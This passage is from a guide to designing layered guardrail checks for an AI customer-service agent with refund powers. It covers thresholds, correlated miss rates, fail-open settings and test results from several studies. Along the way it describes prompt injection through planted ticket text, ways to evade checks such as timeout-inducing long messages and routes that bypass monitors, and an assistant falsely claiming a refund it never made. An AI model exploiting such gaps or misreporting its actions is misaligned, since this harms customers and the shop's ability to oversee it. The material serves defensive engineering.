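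Wrongly blocking an answer wastes the work that went into it, and the customer gets a refusal after waiting through every search and tool call. If the application has already issued a refund, withholding the answer may also lead the customer to ask for the refund again. Pydantic, which makes tools for building agents, removes secrets and personal data from an answer instead of refusing it, because an agent that quotes a password "has still done the work". Arize, a vendor of monitoring software, also recommends redacting wherever possible.

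### Setting a different threshold at each point

These differences affect how suspicious a check should be before it blocks something. Let B be the cost of a wrong block, M the cost of a miss and p the probability that the item is harmful. Blocking is cheaper on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means

p > B / (B + M).

Suppose refusing an honest customer's message costs the shop £2 in staff time, and answering a harmful one costs £50. The input check should block when the probability of harm is above 2/52, or about 4%. For a refund, a wrong block might cost £0.10 for one retry, while a bad refund costs £30. The action check should then block above 0.1/30.1, or about 0.3%. The shop could use the same classifier for both checks, but it should set a much lower blocking threshold for refunds.

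A check that returns only yes or no doesn't show when the model is unsure. In *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, an unsure model sometimes answered "unsafe" as a precaution, and the system treated that answer as definite and blocked harmless questions.

Probabilities can also mislead if they come from a test set with an unrealistic share of attacks. Suppose half the messages in the test set were harmful, and the classifier gives a new message a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. In the shop's traffic, where harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The shop's input check should let that message through.

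## Which checks does a given system need?

A well-chosen threshold doesn't help if the check never receives the harmful text. The table below shows how well a check at each of the five placements can catch each of the four risks. "Caught" means the check has the evidence it needs in time to prevent the harm, "partly" means it has that evidence only in some cases, and "unseen" means it has none. The marks describe what a good check could do, and real products miss more.

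| Check | A user wants harmful help | Someone plants instructions | Private data leaks | An innocent question gets a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Partly: the user may disguise the request or spread it over several messages | Unseen: the instructions arrive later, unless the user pastes them in | Partly: it can remove data the user typed, but not data fetched later | Unseen: the question is harmless |
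| Retrieval | Unseen: the request isn't in the documents | Partly: it reads documents but not tool results | Partly: it can keep personal data out of the index, but not out of order records | Partly: it can find an outdated policy, but not the model's own mistakes |
| Tool-result | Unseen: the request isn't in the tool results | Partly: it reads tool results but not documents | Partly: it can mask details, but the task may need some of them | Partly: it can reject impossible values, such as a delivery before the order date |
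| Action | Partly: it applies only if the help involves a tool | Partly: it can stop a bad refund but not a misleading answer | Partly: it can limit lookups and outgoing messages, but doesn't read the answer | Unseen: the model can answer without a tool |
| Output | Caught: the harmful text has to appear in the answer, though recognising it may take an exchange check | Partly: it can stop a misleading answer but not a refund | Partly: it may not know whose data the answer contains | Partly: it can compare the answer with a source, but the source may be wrong |

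Only one cell reads "caught", so most systems need more than one check. The marks also assume that the text passes through the check. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, point out that an agent can act through routes that bypass a check, and that a second check on the same route as the first doesn't close the others.

### When a second check helps

Suppose the shop's first check misses 10% of attacks, and the shop adds a second check that also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the second check misses a tenth of what gets past the first, and the pair misses

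0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

If the second check instead misses half of the attacks that the first missed, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% of attacks. With ten attacks a day, one gets past both checks every two days rather than every ten days.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks that judge the same input:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

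where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For two 10% miss rates this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so the 5% case corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 1, the second check adds nothing.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much real checks overlap, using 560 agent actions that a check should block. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two language models missed 10.5% each and 5.2% together, almost five times the 1.1% expected from independent errors.

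The rules and the model fail for different reasons. A rule misses any dangerous command whose wording isn't on its list, even if the danger is obvious to a reader. Anthropic found that an activation probe and a text classifier also make somewhat different errors. Two language models, however, tend to find the same cases hard. Yang couldn't determine how much of this overlap came from hard cases rather than something else the models share, but using a judge from another company brought no clear benefit.

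It also helps if checks read different text, because a disguise that fools the input check may not fool the output check, which reads the finished letter. Dreadnode, a security company, applies the same idea to actions. By default, its judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so a planted ticket that misleads the agent can't directly mislead the judge. In Claude Code's auto mode, the action classifier also doesn't see the text that the injection probe scans.

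Yang's results don't cover attackers who adapt to the checks, and they don't prove that the rules and the judges fail independently. The rules also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a separate, mostly cloud-related set that they weren't written to cover, and a check that misses half the attacks adds little even if its errors are independent of the other checks' errors.

Improving one check's score may not improve the whole system. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule set's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

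How escalations are counted can also change the results. One judge escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. At midnight, when nobody at the shop can review a refund, an escalation helps only if the application holds the payment until morning.

A second check also adds false alarms if either check can block a message on its own. If two checks each block 1% of harmless messages, together they block up to 2%.

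### Separate checks for messages, tool results and actions

Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, tested a system from Oracle that has a separate check at each of three points:

| Check | What it reads | If it finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's latest message | Blocks the message |
| Tool-result | Recent tool results and the user's latest message | Blocks the result |
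| Action | The recent conversation and the proposed tool calls | Asks the user to confirm |

All three checks use the same small model, Gemma 4 26B, with different instructions. The action check skips tool calls the developer has marked read-only. None of them reads the final answer.

In applications with several agents, a second layer checks messages between agents, and messages to and from users, against a written description of each agent's role. Ordinary code checks that the agent is allowed to contact the recipient and use that message format, and a language model checks the content.

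Kachuee and colleagues ran six benchmarks with three models as the agent. Without checks, between 27% and 31% of attacks succeeded, and with all of them, between 4% and 9% did. They switched off whole layers for one of the models, GPT-5.6 Terra. These are the attack success rates:

| Checks in use | All six benchmarks | OverThink | Agent Security Bench | AgentLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 34.5% | 44.6% | 23.1% |
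| Input, tool-result and action | 7.8% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 10.2% |
| Role check by language model | 21.7% | 34.6% | 36.6% | 5.7% |
| Both of the above | 5.1% | 0.0% | 14.2% | 4.4% |
| Everything, including fixed rules | 4.8% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 5.0% |

The three checks always ran together, so most of these figures don't show what each placement contributes. OverThink is the exception because its attacks put an irrelevant puzzle in a retrieved document to waste the model's compute, and only the tool-result check reads that document. The check stopped every attack. Just marking the document as untrusted did nearly as well, with 0.7% of attacks succeeding.

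The role check helped more than the fixed rules on AgentLeak, which tests whether agents disclose private data. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who receives it, and the written roles supply that information. The fixed rules added little because most attacks used permitted routes and formats.

One case shows how a check's placement affects the user's task. The user asked for a summary of recent research, but an added instruction told the agent to call a malicious tool. MAS-Guard blocked the message at the input, so no tool ran. Another defence, ToolSafe, blocked the malicious call later, but by then the agent had abandoned the original task. Both count as successful defences, even though the user got no summary in either case.

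Success on ordinary tasks fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Kachuee and colleagues report the total compute used in their experiments but not the delay per request. Checks at the same point run in parallel, but the agent still has to wait for them after each tool result and before each action that changes something.

The shop couldn't rely on this action check alone. It assesses whether the user wanted this kind of action, but doesn't verify the amount, the recipient or compliance with the company's rules. The tests also had no users to answer the confirmation requests, so the system withheld every action it flagged, whereas real customers might approve some of the bad ones.

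### One request through Cloudera's run order

Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* lists the order in which its agent-building tool runs checks around each call to the model:

1. Match forbidden patterns and keywords.
2. Mask personal data.
3. Run the developer's own code.
4. Judge new tool results.
5. Judge the user's message.
6. Call the model.
7. Mask or restore personal data in the response.
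8. Run the developer's own code again.
9. Judge any proposed tool call.
10. Judge the answer.

An agent goes through this sequence several times for one request. When a customer reports a cracked kettle, the message passes the early steps and the model calls a tool to fetch the ticket. Step 9 checks that call, and the tool runs. On the second pass, step 4 checks the ticket before it reaches the model, while step 5 does nothing because it checks each message only once. The model then proposes a refund, which step 9 checks before it is issued. On the last pass, step 10 checks the answer. It skips tool calls, so it doesn't review the refund again.

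Pattern matching comes first because it is almost instant. Masking personal data before steps 4 and 5 also keeps that data from the judge models, which another company may run. But a judge that receives a placeholder can't determine whose address it replaced, so the order tool should check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

According to Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails*, each judge gives a score out of 100 and blocks anything below a threshold. The default threshold is between 70 and 75. The input judge's default weights are 40 for prompt injection, 35 for jailbreaks and 25 for relevance. If the score is a weighted sum, a harmless but completely irrelevant request gets 75 and passes. A shop that wants to reject homework questions would have to change the weights or raise the threshold.

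### Checks for three designs

In Microsoft Foundry's guided set-up, users answer questions about what an agent will do, and the tool recommends checks and where to apply them. If the agent writes or runs code, for example, the tool adds controls for code safety and copied material. The same approach leads to different checks for a public chatbot, an assistant that only answers from the shop's documents, and an assistant that can also issue refunds.

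| Check | Public chatbot | Document assistant | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | General harm | List of permitted purposes | Same list, finished before any refund |
| Retrieval | None | Full scan at indexing | Full scan at indexing |
| Tool-result | None | None | Text written by outsiders |
| Action | None | None | Fixed rules, customer confirmation, staff approval for large refunds |
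| Output | Exchange check | Permitted answers, comparison with sources, approved links | Same, plus comparison with refund records |

#### A public chatbot without tools

A general chatbot can do harm only through its answers, so the exchange check matters most. The developer has to confirm that this check works with streaming. TrueFoundry's gateway, for example, which sits between applications and models, skips output checks when an application streams its answers.

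An input check is worth adding because it saves the cost of answering plainly harmful requests. It can run in parallel with the model, since no tool can act before the check finishes. It should block only clear cases, because the exchange check will evaluate the rest with more evidence. A list of permitted purposes makes no sense for a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

The chatbot has no documents, tool results or actions to check. But if users can upload files or paste in web pages, the developer would need to scan that content for instructions that someone else may have planted. Microsoft runs a similar scan at the user input point.

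This design can't reliably catch an invented fact, because it has no trusted source to check the fact against. A business shouldn't use such a chatbot to answer questions about its own returns policy.

#### An assistant that answers from documents

The shop's assistant has a narrow job, so its input check can use a list of permitted purposes. A pattern check can also remove card numbers before the message reaches the model.

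The retrieval check should scan every passage before it enters the index, and rescan the whole index when the detector changes. Rechecking unchanged passages each time a search fetches them would mostly add false alarms. The shop should leave customers' tickets out of the index, because they are the easiest route for planted instructions and contain most of the private data.

This assistant needs no tool-result or action check, because its only function is a search that the application runs on the shop's own documents, and the search changes nothing.

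An output check should compare statements about refunds and returns with the current policy page, and safety advice with the product's manual. The shop also needs a list of permitted answers. The corresponding check by Pal and colleagues at Uber looks for abilities the agent claims but doesn't have. In the shop, it could catch the assistant telling a customer "I've refunded your order" when it has no refund tool. The list would also exclude threatening letters, so the shop doesn't need a separate check for general harm.

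A few lines of code can also remove links to any site the shop hasn't approved. Then, even if the scan misses a planted instruction, the reply to a customer can't include a working link to a fraudster's payment page.

#### The same assistant with refund powers

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each tool's risk as low, medium or high, based on whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The shop might rate its help search as low and refunds as high. Order lookups change nothing, but they can expose private data, so they warrant at least a medium rating.

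The shop should apply its fixed rules on order ownership, refund amounts and payment cards before every lookup or refund, and keep a running total to stop repeated refunds. These rules still work if every detector misses a planted instruction.

The shop also needs to make sure the customer wants the refund. A model could check this, but a confirmation button that displays the order and the amount is simpler and gives clearer evidence. The shop can therefore leave out a model check on refunds. It would need a model check if the assistant could also email outsiders, because fixed rules can't determine whether an email reveals too much.

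OpenAI's guide suggests human oversight for large refunds until developers have more confidence in the agent. If the assistant issues 200 refunds a day and 5% are above £100, staff would have ten a day to approve, which is few enough to read carefully.

The tool-result check can skip prices and dates from the shop's own database, but it should cover tickets, delivery notes and courier pages, where outsiders can write anything. The fixed rules already limit the financial damage, so this check can delete or mark a suspicious passage and let the task continue. The shop should test the assistant with and without this check, because some models already resist nearly all planted instructions.

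The output check now has to confirm that any refund the assistant reports appears in the payment record. If it doesn't, the application should correct the sentence that reports the refund and keep the rest of the answer. None of these checks can detect a false damage report, so the shop might ask for a photograph for refunds above a certain amount.

### When the check itself fails

When a check times out or goes offline, the application must either fail open and let the text or action through, or fail closed and block it. Speakeasy, a developer tools company, lets customers choose separately for each check that uses a language model.

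Suppose the input check fails on 0.1% of the shop's 10,000 daily messages, and one message in 1,000 is harmful. Failing open is then the better choice. Failing closed would turn away ten customers a day, while failing open would leave a harmful message unchecked about once every 100 days, and the model may refuse that message anyway.

The refund rules should fail closed so that the system never sends money unchecked. With 200 refunds a day and the same failure rate, only about one refund every five days would have to wait.

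The other checks can use a fallback. A new document can stay out of the index until the scan works again. If the tool-result check couldn't scan a ticket, the agent can continue without the ticket's text. If the comparison with the returns policy fails, the application can show the customer the policy page itself.

These estimates assume that failures are random, but an attacker may be able to cause them, for example with a message so long that the check times out. In MAS-Guard, the checks on messages between agents let a message through if they exceed an optional time limit, which Kachuee and colleagues set at 45 seconds in most tests. The shop should limit the length of messages and treat a timeout on an unusually long one as suspicious.

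TrueFoundry offers three settings. "Enforce" blocks when the check finds a violation or hits an error, "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks only for violations, and "Audit" logs everything without blocking. TrueFoundry calls "Enforce But Ignore On Error" "the safest default", which is reasonable for a chatbot's input check but wrong for a check on refunds.

### Logging before blocking

TrueFoundry advises developers to start with Audit and switch to blocking once the results look right. This suits any check that uses a classifier or a model, because developers don't yet know its false positive rate on the shop's own traffic. Confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless messages. The input check receives that many in a morning, but a check on 200 refunds a day would need 15 days.

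The shop should protect its money from the first day by blocking any refund that breaks its fixed rules. For the first two weeks, staff can also review each refund before approving it. If the shop is considering a model check on refunds, it can log the model's verdicts during that time and compare them with the staff's decisions.

### Testing each check and then the whole system

Each check first needs a test on the kind of text it will read, including long tickets, ordinary complaints and manuals full of instructions.

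The next test should confirm that each check runs in the assembled application. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice for Foundry covers harmful content that passes through tool calls because nobody turned on the checks at those points. The developer can configure every check to block a harmless test phrase, then put that phrase into a message, a document, a tool result, a proposed action and an answer. If the phrase gets through at any point, the check there isn't working.

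The developer should run one set of attacks through the whole system and record which checks miss each attack. Switching off one check at a time shows what each one adds. If removing a check doesn't increase the number of successful attacks and the assistant completes more ordinary tasks, the system is better without it.

Testing whether checks miss the same attacks takes a larger sample than a developer might expect. If one of 100 test attacks gets past every check, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, so the test can't reliably distinguish independent checks from ones whose errors overlap heavily. Several hundred varied attacks would give a much clearer result.

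The last test should let people or an AI attacker adapt their attacks to the complete system. Another test should measure delay and how well the system handles ordinary tasks. Results from testing each check alone can't replace either test. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined several safeguards, the system refused more harmless requests than expected from measuring each one alone.
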